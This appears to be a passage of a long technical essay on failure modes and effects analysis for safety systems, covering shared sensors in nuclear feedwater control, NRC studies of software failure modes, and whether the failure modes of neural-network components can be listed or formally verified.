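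The selector changes the answer to the second question in the IEEE 603 flow chart from yes to no. The controller may still make a small adjustment when a channel fails, but the adjustment no longer leads to a condition that requires protection. The analysis therefore no longer has to include the second random failure, and the plant can remove the low-flow trip and its four channels. If the plant relies on the low-flow trip instead of the selector, all three answers remain yes, and the trip provides another way to stop the reactor.

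Another option is to add a fourth channel to measure level, which Erin notes designers had done before. If one channel misleads the controller and another fails at random, two good channels remain to vote. The flow comparison is then unnecessary, but a faulty channel can still disturb the plant if the controller takes its signal from that channel alone.

Of these options, only the selector reduces the number of demands on the protection system, which is a benefit. Its advocates also had an interest in the outcome, because Westinghouse owned the patent and was supplying the equipment for Diablo Canyon.

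### The selector needs an analysis too

The selector prevents the interaction only while it works. Erin describes this protection as "contingent on its ability to select the median signal". The selector also runs on equipment in the plant's control system, which nobody is supposed to rely on for safety. A plant that removes the low-flow trip therefore replaces part of its protection system with a control-system device.

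Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the selector can fail. If its output sticks at 50 per cent, the controller no longer responds to the true level, which may drift down until the reactor has to trip. But each level channel sends its vote directly to the protection system, so all three votes are still available, and two would remain after a random failure. A stuck selector can therefore create a demand on the protection system without weakening its response.

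A selector that passes on the highest reading instead of the median is more troublesome. While the three channels agree, the two readings are almost the same, so the plant runs normally and the fault stays latent until a channel fails high. The controller then follows that channel and cuts the feedwater, as it would have done with no selector. If another channel fails too, there is no low-level trip, and the plant can no longer fall back on the low-flow trip.

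This accident requires a latent fault in the selector as well as two failed level channels, whereas two failed channels were enough in the original design without a low-flow trip. The argument for the selector therefore depends on finding latent faults quickly. At Diablo Canyon, Westinghouse provided a test that staff could run while the plant was operating to check that the selector was choosing the median. The report also describes continuous self-checks and includes a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

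The patent adds alarms for failed level channels. The selector compares every pair of readings and raises an alarm if two differ by too much. If channel B fails, its reading differs too much from both A's and C's, which sets off two of the three alarms. When another failure sets off the third, the selector holds its last good value and switches the feedwater to manual control.

This works if the channels fail separately. If B and C drift upwards together, perhaps because the same technician miscalibrated both, they still agree with each other and disagree with A, so the alarms are the same as if A had failed low. The selector continues to pass on a false median, the level falls, and only A can vote for a trip. A common-cause failure of two channels would therefore bring back the original interaction even though the selector is working correctly.

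### Putting numbers on shared sensors

Process plants have adopted a similar arrangement, in which the same three sensors supply a median to the controller and a two-out-of-three vote to the safety system. The industry's risk calculations assume that a safety system is independent of the causes it protects against. Dowell (2021), in *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*, points out that sharing sensors breaks this basic assumption and calculates how much the sharing matters.

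He began with a fault tree but found it hard to represent failures and repairs that happen in a particular order. He used a Markov model instead, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Here, the sensor group can have all its sensors working, one failed, or at least two failed. With two failed, the group can no longer detect the dangerous condition. Dowell assumed that:

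- each sensor fails 0.0167 times a year, or about once in 60 years
- the system detects 90 per cent of these failures, either because a sensor drifts away from the other two or because its signal goes out of range
- technicians repair each detected failure within 72 hours
- an annual test finds the remaining 10 per cent
- technicians sometimes miscalibrate two or three sensors together

The model gives a probability of 5.62 × 10⁻⁴ that the sensor group cannot respond when needed, or about one in 1,800. Dowell converts this into a failure rate λ with the standard approximation

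PFD = λT / 2

where PFD is the probability of failure on demand and T is the time between tests. The formula reflects the fact that a failure at a random moment goes undetected, on average, for half the interval between tests. With T at one year, λ comes to 1.12 × 10⁻³ a year, or about once in 890 years. The group is therefore roughly fifteen times as reliable as one sensor.

The two results can't simply be multiplied, because the controller and the safety system share three sensors. If two of those sensors read wrongly in the same direction, they give the controller a wrong reading and outvote the good sensor at the same time. The safety system doesn't prevent these accidents, so the better estimate is about one accident in 890 years. Multiplying 1.12 × 10⁻³ control failures a year by a 5.62 × 10⁻⁴ chance that the safety system fails would wrongly give one in 1.6 million years. The two FMEA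 teams made a qualitative version of this mistake when each assumed that the other's system was healthy.

Dowell's figures also allow a rough comparison with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | What causes an accident | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor for both control and safety | The sensor fails | Once in 60 years |
| Three shared sensors | Two are in a failed state together | Once in 890 years |
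| One sensor for control and three others for safety | The control sensor fails while two safety sensors are out of action | Once in 107,000 years |

These estimates count every sensor failure as dangerous and leave out valves and computers, which can also fail. The last estimate also assumes that the control sensor fails independently of the others. Even so, keeping the sensors separate reduces this kind of accident about 120-fold compared with sharing three, and it takes only one more sensor.

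Miscalibration probably accounts for most of the risk in the shared group. With Dowell's failure rates and an annual test, independent failures alone would disable two sensors with a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Dowell's result is about 160 times larger, presumably because of errors that affect several sensors at once. If so, a plant would reduce the risk more by having different technicians calibrate the sensors than by buying better sensors.

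Dowell concludes that the shared group is good enough for safety functions in the two lowest of the process industry's four grades if the plant meets several conditions. Technicians must complete repairs within 72 hours, the safety system must power the sensors, and the controller must still calculate its signal correctly after one sensor fails. The controller must also switch to manual and close its valve whenever the safety system trips. Otherwise, it might try to reopen the valve in response to the zero reading that follows a trip.

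### Assuming that the controller can do anything

The steam-generator analysis depends on knowing how channel 1 can go wrong. An analyst could not list every possible misbehaviour of every controller in a power station. Under US guidance, analysts avoid much of this work by concentrating on the protection system.

NRC's *Standard Format and Content of Safety Analysis Reports for Nuclear Power Plants* (1978), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.70, describes what a company should include in an application to build or run a reactor. The applicant is expected to show that the protection system can cope with all failure modes of the control systems, including gross ones. An applicant who shows this does not have to show that the controllers are trustworthy. The guide is still current. According to NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of August 2025, the application for a small modular reactor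 at Clinch River used it, and the agency has postponed its withdrawal.

The feedwater controller's gross failures are easy to list because the valve limits what the controller can do. At the extremes, it can shut off the feedwater or open the valve fully. If the protection system can handle both from any starting condition, it usually does not matter whether the cause was a bad sensor, a programming error or a careless adjustment. The same argument would cover a learned controller, because it does not depend on how the controller computes its commands.

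The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 7.7 Control Systems* (2015) applies this approach in more detail. Reviewers check that no failure of a control component makes conditions worse than the upsets already covered by the plant's safety analysis. They consider digital failure modes, including software design errors. They also check that the analysis covers what happens when a control system acts as well as when it fails to act, since a controller that responds normally during an accident might make it worse. They do not have to consider several independent control failures at once.

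The steam generator illustrates two limits of assuming the worst of a controller. An analyst who checks only the extremes may miss a slow drift, which can escape a trip that would catch a sudden loss of feedwater. And if the controller shares a sensor with the protection system, the failure that drives the valve to an extreme may also remove one of the protection system's votes. The assumption works only after the analyst has examined the shared equipment and established how much of the protection system will be available.

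A controller that commands several parts of a plant adds a difficulty, because one wrong input can lead to several wrong outputs. Babcock and Wilcox, which supplied the Three Mile Island plant, built reactors with an integrated control system that coordinates the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine. After the 1979 accident, the NRC adopted a rule for these reactors alone that requires an FMEA of the integrated control system, including failures of its input and output signals. The signals matter because a sound controller will issue harmful commands if its inputs are wrong, as the feedwater controller does when channel 1 sticks.

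The NRC also studied control-system failures across the whole industry. The study, Item A-47, began as a listed issue in 1978 and became one of the agency's "unresolved safety issues" in 1981. Staff looked for failures, alone or in selected combinations, that could overpressurize, overcool, overheat or overfill parts of a plant or disturb the chain reaction. They published their findings in 1989.

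The NRC concluded that most plants already had substantial protection against control failures, which broadly supports the strategy of relying on the protection system. But the staff found that some plants needed more protection. They recommended systems to keep the reactor vessel or steam generators from overfilling and to keep steam generators from drying out, with regular checks that these systems worked. They also recommended changing some emergency procedures so that operators could shut a plant down safely after a small leak of reactor coolant.

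In the example, overfilling occurs when channel 1 reads low, because the controller responds by adding water. The level rises, but a trip that responds only to low level does not detect this. A median selector would prevent overfilling when a single channel fails, but not when the feedwater valve sticks open. Protecting against a stuck-open valve requires a separate function that stops the feedwater when the level is high.

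## Can the failure modes of ordinary software be listed?

An analyst can assume that a feedwater controller will fail in the worst possible way because the protection system is there to stop the reactor. The protection system's own software seldom has a second such system to back it up. Designers of a digital protection system have to show that its program will trip the reactor when needed, and an FMEA would require a list of the ways the program can fail. The NRC made the best-documented attempt to find such a list.

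### The NRC's search for a list

In April 2008 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, warned that engineers did not understand the failure modes of digital systems well. On 26 June the NRC's Commissioners told their staff to report on progress in identifying and analysing these failure modes and discuss whether analysts could use them to calculate risk.

The staff interviewed 22 specialists in 2010, from organizations including NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, Siemens and several universities, and held a two-day meeting, but this did not produce a usable list. They then reviewed more than 150 publications and unpublished documents, consulted five more specialists, and reported the results in NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (Research Information Letter 1002).

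The staff compared eleven lists of software failure modes, using a list of four from the French nuclear safety institute, IRSN, as their baseline. In the IRSN list, a software module may act at the wrong time, give a wrong value, do something unwanted, or interfere with another module. The other ten lists contained 57 modes in total, and their sources included software for car brakes and steering, NASA's records of anomalies, and databases of instrument failures. The staff matched 41 of the 57 with at least one of the four IRSN modes. Some of the remaining 16 were causes rather than visible behaviour. Others, such as intermittent output, were missing from the IRSN list.

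The matching also involved some judgement. A program that stops unexpectedly, for example, counts as a timing problem in the letter's text but as a wrong value in its tables.

The staff merged the eleven sets into one, Set L, which has nine modes. The examples here are mostly from the boiler:

| Failure mode in Set L | Example |
|---|---|
| No output on demand | The water passes 95 °C and the cut-out sends no signal to the shut-off valve |
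| Output without demand | The cut-out closes the valve while the water is at 60 °C |
| Incorrect output value | The controller opens the burner valve 80 per cent when its program should give 40 |
| Output at the wrong time | The cut-out sends its signal ten minutes late |
| Output too short or too long | The pump should run for five minutes after the burner stops, but runs for one |
| Intermittent output | A loose connection lets some of the controller's signals through and not others |
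| Fluttering output | The controller opens and closes the valve several times a second and wears it out |
| Interference | A routine that records temperatures takes so much processor time that the cut-out responds late |
| Byzantine behaviour (arbitrary behaviour in a system of several computers) | A faulty sensor unit sends 60 °C to one computer and 100 °C to its backup, so the two disagree |

Five of these modes also appear in the staff's list for a simple shut-off valve. Set L can cover both a valve and a program because it describes only a device's outputs.

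The NRC staff concluded that Set L could help designers decide what a system has to withstand, and help engineers diagnose a system whose performance is getting worse. They did not think it would necessarily help a reviewer decide whether a system was safe enough. A particular system might have failure modes missing from the set, and might lack some that the set includes. Four of the experts thought it unlikely that anyone could list every failure mode of a moderately complex digital system. Michael Holloway of NASA said that for such a system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set".

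A list of failure modes can be complete if it is vague enough. Many aerospace and car companies start with two or three modes, such as a function that is missing when needed, present when not needed, or incorrect. It is hard to think of a mistake outside all three. But "incorrect" covers values with quite different effects. On Flight 72, a false angle of attack of about 26° made the aircraft pitch down, whereas one above 30° would have switched stall protection off. An analyst who writes "incorrect angle of attack" in one row has to choose which effect to trace, or add rows for particular values and no longer be sure that the list is complete.

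### Faults that wait for an input

The failure modes of software are hard to list because software and hardware go wrong in different ways. A valve that fails used to work, whereas a program that gives a wrong answer to some combination of inputs would have given the same answer when it was first installed, if it had received those inputs in the same internal state. Some of the NRC's experts therefore considered the phrase "software failure" meaningless or misleading. The staff used "fault modes" for software and kept "failure modes" for the system as a whole.

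Suppose the boiler's controller cannot handle the date 29 February. It may work for almost four years and then leave the house cold for a day. An engineer could record this as one failure in four years, but that rate could not be interpreted like a valve's failure rate. Every boiler of that model would stop on the same morning, a spare controller with the same program would stop too, and a new controller from the same factory would have the same fault. Once a programmer corrected the fault, the rate would no longer apply.

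*Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance*, a joint NRC and IRSN study (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011), reports a dormant fault of this kind at the Bruce-4 reactor in Canada. In January 1990, a computer was controlling the position of the refuelling machine, which was locked onto one of the reactor's fuel channels. A minor fault elsewhere in the plant made the computer switch to another routine, and it stored the wrong place in the program to return to. When it resumed, it released the machine's brake. The refuelling assembly dropped about 0.9 metres, damaging the channel and causing a small loss of coolant.

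A safety function can also degrade even when every part meets its specification. Two software modules may pass their tests, both separately and together, yet the correct output of one may disturb the other in an untested situation. An FMEA starts from a failed part, so it is poorly suited to finding such interactions. Digital systems in US nuclear plants had behaved unexpectedly even after extensive FMEAs, so the industry paid the Electric Power Research Institute to try other methods. These included system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from unsafe control actions instead of component failures.

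### Too many faults to list, and no good way to group them

Betancourt and colleagues estimated how many faults a protection program could contain. The decision to trip a reactor typically depends on more than 50 measurements, and the computer converts each into one of more than 100 values. The number of possible input combinations is therefore at least

100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

which is more than the number of atoms in the universe, about 10⁸⁰. For each combination, the program should either trip the reactor or leave it running, so it can be wrong in one way. There are thus at least 10¹⁰⁰ different faulty programs that give the wrong answer to exactly one combination. A computer that checked ten billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10⁸² years. Programs with several wrong answers add to the total, and if the output can also depend on past inputs, the total has no limit.

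These numbers alone do not rule out FMEA. An analyst needs only one row for all the causes that leave a valve stuck open, and the number of software faults would matter little if they fell into similar groups. Betancourt and colleagues considered grouping the faults by cause and by effect, and rejected both.

Software faults can be grouped by cause into a short list of human mistakes. A requirement may be missing or wrong, or a programmer may implement it incorrectly, add a function that nobody asked for, or use a faulty bought-in component. However, an analyst can't predict what a program will do next from knowing that a requirement is missing, as they could for a valve that is stuck open. They would have to trace every possible behaviour of the program.

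Grouping by effect gives the four French modes, which do describe behaviour, but their consequences depend on the rest of the program. If one module delivers a value late, the next may detect the delay and run without the value for a few cycles with no further effect, or it may use an old value and send a wrong command. Interference is even harder to trace, because a faulty module may overwrite the memory of another module with which it exchanges no data, and the damage may appear six months later. Unless the analyst studies the code and the timing in great detail, the only safe entry in the effects column is that the safety function may fail. Every row would then have the same entry, and the table would not help find the fault.

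The faults actually present in a program are also hard to find. A carefully developed safety program should contain few, and its developers would already have corrected any they knew about.

Betancourt and colleagues checked this reasoning against four incidents, including Bruce-4, and judged that FMEA would not have revealed the fault in any of them. In January 1990, one misplaced statement in a telephone exchange's program caused a major breakdown of AT&T's national network. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance data 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence because its software converted a number to a format too small to hold it.

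In 2005 the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona discovered a software defect in its protection channels. If redundant input cards in one channel failed, the computer was supposed to trip that channel. Instead, the software would use the last good value, which could have hidden a real need to trip. All the channels had the same defect. An ordinary hardware FMEA might well include a row for failed input cards, which would at least direct attention to the right place. But an analyst working from the requirements would have wrongly listed the effect as "channel trips". To find the defect, someone had to compare the requirement with the code or test the program with the cards failed.

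The joint study concluded that FMEA contributes only marginally to showing a regulator that complex software is safe. It explains why a regulator could not treat a completed FMEA table as evidence that few faults remained. The argument is mainly analytical and its examples are four known accidents and defects, so it does not measure how often FMEA finds faults in practice.

### Six software versions of FMEA

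Engineers had tried to adapt the method to software anyway. The NRC staff found six versions, all derived from hardware techniques. The versions differ mainly in how closely the analyst looks at the code.

Peter Goddard, an engineer in the car industry, described an early analysis that treats each piece of software as a closed box, and a later one that examines every variable and algorithm. He told the NRC that the later one was "becoming moot" because it took so much labour. Bowles and Wan added a separate analysis of the interfaces between modules and tried their version on a small controller that keeps a ball suspended at a set height in a tube. Lutz and Woodhouse examined the requirements of 24 software modules for two spacecraft, using one table for faulty data and another for faulty events, such as a wrong calculation or command.

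The other three versions depend more on the code or on computer tools. Hecht and colleagues automated much of the work for programs designed in a standard graphical modelling language. Nathaniel Ozarin gave one variable at a time an unintended value and traced what followed. Neal Snooke had a computer turn the source code into a model and trace faulty values through it, although this worked only for part of the Java language.

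Ozarin observed that an analysis further from the code is less tedious but also less accurate, because it relies more on what the programmers intended. An analyst who relied on those intentions could have got the Palo Verde row wrong. Staying close to the code has a weakness too. Hecht and colleagues pointed out that analyzing one output variable at a time misses programming errors that affect several.

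The NRC staff found no standard procedure among the six methods and no version that suited every programming language. None of the methods identified faults caused by interactions between systems or between a system and its surroundings. The staff saw no sound technical basis for requiring companies to submit such an analysis.

They accepted that the methods had been useful in design. Goddard aimed to show that if something went wrong in hardware or software, the rest of the system would detect it and respond safely. A designer can do this without listing every fault. Lutz and Woodhouse also found their analysis feasible and useful for a large, well-documented system, though it was time-consuming and often tedious.

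### A defect that testing and proof had missed

The strongest evidence in favour of failure analysis for software comes from the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute, which was developing a digital protection system for reactors. One small, critical module had already been tested and formally verified, which means using mathematical proof to show that a program has stated properties. Failure analysis then found a defect that both methods had missed.

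The two accounts of this work differ on the method. The NRC letter attributes the discovery to software FMEA, and Betancourt and colleagues to a software version of fault tree analysis. In their more detailed account, the Korean team first looked for software behaviour that could lead to each system hazard. The team then chose the most serious hazard, a failure to trip on demand, and worked backwards from it through the program's logic.

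If the detailed account is right, the discovery does not show that software failure modes can be listed. The team started from one unwanted result and searched for ways to reach it, so they could ignore every fault that did not lead there. This made the search much smaller, but they still applied the method only to a small module. According to the NRC, they did not claim it would work for a system as large as those in recent reactor applications.

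The case also shows that a formal proof covers only the properties someone has thought to specify. Betancourt and colleagues did not settle whether regulators should accept occasional misses and ask for an overlapping analysis, or focus on improving the specifications used for proof and testing. Until the specifications improve, the overlapping analysis seems worth the effort for a small module on which a reactor trip depends.

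### Lists for estimating risk

An analyst can estimate how often a system will fail from a less complete list of failure modes than a reviewer needs to confirm that nothing is missing. If a company has good records of how often a protection channel fails to give a trip signal, the total includes failures from causes that no one has listed.

The Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) formed a task group to develop a taxonomy of failure modes. Ten organizations from North America, Europe and Asia contributed examples. The interim list had seven modes for a reactor protection system, including a late signal to act, a spurious signal and an adverse effect on other functions. The NRC staff judged that the seven modes had only four distinct effects and added nothing to the French set for judging safety, although they were more informative for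 diagnosis.

The agency's taxonomy covers hardware and software at several levels of abstraction. A high-level failure mode might be a whole channel giving no trip signal, and a low-level one might be a single circuit with its output stuck. An analyst can use the level for which failure data exist. This is sensible for a risk model, but it does not show whether a particular program contains a fault that the data do not reflect.

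In the NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009), Brookhaven National Laboratory used detailed lists to build a risk model of a digital feedwater controller. The system had a main processor, a backup processor, and separate controllers for the feedwater valves and pump. External timers monitored the two processors.

The procedure had four main steps:

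1. The team divided the controller into modules and the modules into components, and listed the failure modes of each component.
2. They built a computer tool that linked the modules' inputs and outputs, and used data from plant operation to set up a case in which everything worked.
3. They used the tool to examine component failures and sequences of failures, with fixed criteria for deciding whether the whole system had failed.
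4. They put the results into a Markov model, the kind that Dowell used for shared sensors, and combined them with component failure rates to estimate how often the plant would lose automatic control of its feedwater.

The model covered single failures and sequences of two or three. An analyst could not work through these by hand, because a system with only 100 failure modes has 9,900 sequences of two different failures and 970,200 of three. The tool therefore partly answers the objection that effects are too hard to trace through a digital system, but it can trace only the failures that the team put into it.

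Brookhaven also compared the estimate with operating experience and calculated how much the backup processor and the external timers improved reliability. The study showed the approach was feasible, and the team expected it to work for protection systems too. But they said the model was not suitable for regulatory decisions and that modelling software failures needed more research. The work is therefore better evidence that analysts can model the failures of digital components than that they can model mistakes in a program.

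### The state of the failure data

Risk models of this kind need records of past failures, which have long existed for hardware. The NRC staff gave the example of three-phase induction motors, which vary greatly in size but all have a stator, a rotor, a shaft and bearings, so a worn bearing in one motor is some guide to what will happen in others. Digital protection systems differ much more in design and conditions of use. Their failure records also lose relevance when a programmer fixes a fault, because the fix changes the program, whereas a technician replaces a failed bearing with another of the same type. The staff described the available digital data as scattered and statistically insignificant.

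Idaho National Laboratory has since assembled a larger set of records for the regulator, published in June 2026 as the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*. The records came from the US nuclear industry's own reporting system, with digital failures from 1997 to 2023, and from the event reports that plant owners must send to the NRC, from 2016 to 2023. The laboratory separated hardware failures from software failures in both sources, classified them by the plant system affected, examined their causes, and counted the reactor trips that digital equipment had caused.

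The study still lists reliable failure estimates and common-cause failures among the main challenges for digital equipment. It recommends that the NRC consider adding digital failures to its system for collecting and coding operating data, and updating its reliability database. Eighteen years after the Commissioners' instruction, regular collection of these data was still a proposal. Better records should improve the estimates for digital hardware, and perhaps for programs that many plants run unchanged. They will help less with a program that only one plant uses, or one that its owner has just revised.

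## Can the failure modes of a learned component be listed?

Suppose a plant replaces its feedwater controller with a neural network. The network receives the three level readings, the steam flow and the feedwater flow. Several times a second, it sends the feedwater valve a position between 0 per cent (shut) and 100 per cent (fully open). Failure records help least with programs like this one, which would be retrained from time to time and run at few other plants. The protection system is unchanged and still trips the reactor when any two level channels read below 20 per cent.

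An analyst could list this controller's failure modes as wrong outputs, as the inputs that trigger them, or as causes inside the network. Engineers can often list all three for a simple mechanical part. For example, a shut-off valve may stay open (the output) in very cold weather (the trigger) because its grease has stiffened (the cause). For a learned component, engineers can in general complete only the list of wrong outputs.

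### Dividing up the outputs

At any moment, the valve command either arrives on time or does not. If it does, it is either a number between 0 and 100 or something the valve cannot use. A usable number is close enough to the right value, too high or too low. These alternatives cover every case, so every wrong command fits one of the listed failure modes, even if nobody has imagined that command.

The analyst can add patterns over time, such as a command that swings up and down. It also helps to mark off commands that are wrong but plausible. They overlap with "too high" and "too low", but a simple check on the command's range and speed will not reveal them. The FMEA rows for the learned controller then look like this:

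| Valve command | Effect on the steam generator | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Absent or unusable | Valve holds its position or springs shut, depending on its design, so the level drifts or falls | Low-level trip, or high-level shut-off if the level rises |
| Too low | Level falls | Low-level trip |
| Too high | Level rises and may overfill the steam generator | Separate function that stops the feedwater at high level |
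| Late | Level swings after each change in steam flow | Either function, if a swing reaches its limit |
| Unstable | Level oscillates and the valve wears | Either function, though wear may go unnoticed until maintenance |
| Plausible but wrong | Level drifts slowly or settles at the wrong value | None until the level reaches a limit |

The same rows would apply to a conventional controller, and they resemble a shorter version of Set L, the NRC's list of software failure modes. A functional FMEA starts from what a component should do rather than from its parts, and it has never required the analyst to know why an output is wrong. An analyst can trace the effects of a shut feedwater valve without understanding the network, but the rows are the same whether the controller is good or terrible.

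An analyst also has to be able to predict a failure's effects from its category. This is easier for a feedwater valve, because opening it further always lets in more water, so the effects of most positions lie between those of shut and fully open. An object detector's labels have no such order. In the Tempe crash, the system discarded the pedestrian's recorded movement each time it changed the label, and a row for "wrong label" in a failure-mode table would not have led an analyst to predict that.

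### Deciding that an output is wrong

An analyst can call a command "too high" only by comparing it with a right value. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of a specification among the main differences between learned components and ordinary software. It cites the slogan "data is the new specification", meaning that developers supply examples instead of writing rules. The requirement for an object detector commonly becomes a limit on its error rate. For a controller trained by trial and error, it becomes a reward, a score that training tries to maximize. An analyst can't use either one to determine whether a particular output is right.

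This objection weakens the list of outputs less than it seems to, because an FMEA traces effects on the plant, and the plant has requirements even if the network has none. The steam generator must neither run dry nor overfill, and the taxiing aircraft described earlier must stay within five metres of the centreline. An analyst can call a command too low if it lets the water fall towards the trip limit, without knowing the ideal command to the nearest per cent.

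The lack of a rule matters much more for triggers. Without a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, nobody can work out beforehand which images a detector will get wrong.

### Why triggers and causes resist listing

If each of the feedwater controller's five inputs can take 1,000 values, they can combine in 10¹⁵ ways at any one moment. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels of each colour, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

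As with software faults, the large number of failing inputs would not matter if they fell into groups that someone could describe. Engineers list conditions where they expect trouble, such as "low sun", "winter clothes" or "start-up", and these entries are useful for choosing tests. But the network's errors need not match them. It may handle most images in low sun correctly and fail on one in ordinary daylight that looks unremarkable to a person.

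Retraining can make a list of failing inputs out of date, because each new version of the network may fail on different inputs. The list of possible outputs stays valid, because the valve command still lies between 0 and 100 whatever the network's new weights are.

Causes are hard to list for a different reason. The parts of a neural network are simple arithmetic units, often called neurons, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that these lack the clear meaning that variables have in an ordinary program. An FMEA row for neuron 117 would have no intended function to start from. When the network gives a wrong answer, every neuron in it may have done its arithmetic correctly. An ordinary hardware FMEA can still cover faults in the computer that runs the network, such as a bad memory chip corrupting a stored value.

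There is one sense in which the causes can be listed completely. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's overall error, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, into three parts:

```
Error of the trained network  =  estimation error  +  approximation error  +  Bayes error
```

Suppose a detector misclassifies 5 images in 100. The best possible network with the same architecture would misclassify 3, and even a perfect classifier would get 1 wrong because the people who labelled the images disagree. The estimation error is 5 − 3 = 2, which better training could remove. The approximation error is 3 − 1 = 2, and removing it would require a different architecture. The remaining 1 is the Bayes error, which only better data can reduce.

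The division covers all of the error, but it doesn't help fill in a failure-mode table, because it applies to the total and can't be used to assign a particular missed pedestrian to one of the three parts. Developers can use it to organize their work, but they can't measure the parts exactly because nobody knows the error of the best possible network.

### Khlaaf's critique of hardware methods

Some safety specialists reject FMEA for AI, except for the hardware. Khlaaf (2023) argues this view most fully in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits that dates from March 2023 but appeared as a preprint only in June 2026.

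Khlaaf argues that FMEA belongs to hardware engineering, where parts have known functions and fail randomly at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning only a change to the design or its documentation will remove their cause. Like Betancourt and colleagues, she objects that a method focused on defective parts overlooks failures of the system as a whole.

She adds that software safety standards rely on rigorous development because they assume that engineers determine what a program does by how they design and build it. The design of a learned model, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A team could therefore follow every recommended practice for the code and still not know how the component will behave.

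This last argument is the strongest, and it applies to more than FMEA. The distinction between random and systematic failures has a narrower effect. It is a good reason not to give a table row the kind of failure rate used for valves, but a row does not need one. The steam-generator analysis traced the effects of a stuck level channel without an estimate of how often channels stick.

Khlaaf also calls machine-learning models non-deterministic. But a feedwater network whose values stay fixed between retrainings will normally give the same command for the same inputs, so its failures are as systematic as those of any program. She also says software FMEA typically concerns industrial logic controllers and configurable chips, whereas the versions the NRC reviewed included work on cars and spacecraft.

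She is mainly concerned with general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude, whose developers had not stated the conditions in which they were meant to work. She proposes that developers define an operating domain and search it systematically for hazards by examining the application, the people involved, the exposed parts of the system and its assets. In one of her examples, a calculation in a car's planning software produces an invalid number, which carries through to the speed limit value and causes uncontrolled acceleration. In another, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because the training data did not represent it properly.

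Each of these entries gives a source, a trigger and an effect, much like an FMEA row. The search starts from uses and people as well as parts, so it should find hazards that a parts list would miss, but an analyst still has to think of each one.

### Assuming the worst, or allowing less

Since nobody can list the triggers, designers may try to make them matter less. They can do this for the learned feedwater controller by assuming its worst output, the strategy already described for control systems. An argument based on that assumption still holds after the controller is retrained.

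The strategy still requires a separate analysis of any equipment shared with the protection system. A learned controller may increase the amount of shared equipment, since it may well use more instruments than the controller it replaces. Training can combine signals that no engineer would have known how to combine.

The strategy is also much less helpful for a car's perception network. In the worst case, the network always reports an empty road, so a monitor would have to detect every obstacle by itself.

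Narrowing the operating domain removes many triggers at once. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but not necessarily in a city or in bad weather. The feedwater controller's domain can be stated in numbers, such as reactor power between 30 and 100 per cent, but "clear weather" has no equivalent in pixel values. A car's domain can therefore be narrowly described and still contain far too many images to check. Narrowing the domain also gives up some of the benefit of learned components, because Bensalem and colleagues observe that developers turn to them when the surroundings are open and changing.

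A domain can even exclude the cases that an FMEA is meant to examine. If the feedwater controller's domain requires all instruments to be working, its developers may never train or test it with a stuck level channel, even though a channel can still stick in operation.

### Checking every input to a small network

If the network and its domain are both small enough, a computer can check all inputs without testing them one by one. The method relies on a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the computer fixes which neurons pass their numbers on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a region breaks a stated rule.

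Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If x lies between −1 and 1, y cannot exceed 1, and three cases are enough to prove this for infinitely many inputs. If x is positive, only the first neuron passes its number on, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, only the second does, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, y is zero.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Developers had produced 45 neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, that could replace the table. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could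 not rule out wrong advice in situations between the cases tested.

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

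With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of passing and blocking, so the program must avoid examining most of them. Reluplex begins with trial values that may break the rules for some neurons and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after it has repaired the same neuron several times. The table gives the results for ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
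|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Held for all |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
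| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated |
| Consistent advice in particular regions (three properties) | 1 for each | Held |

The violation after "weak left" was a real defect. The program found an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row occurred because the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report was later judged acceptable. Even a check of every input covers only the property that someone has written down, as the Korean team's formal proof had also shown.

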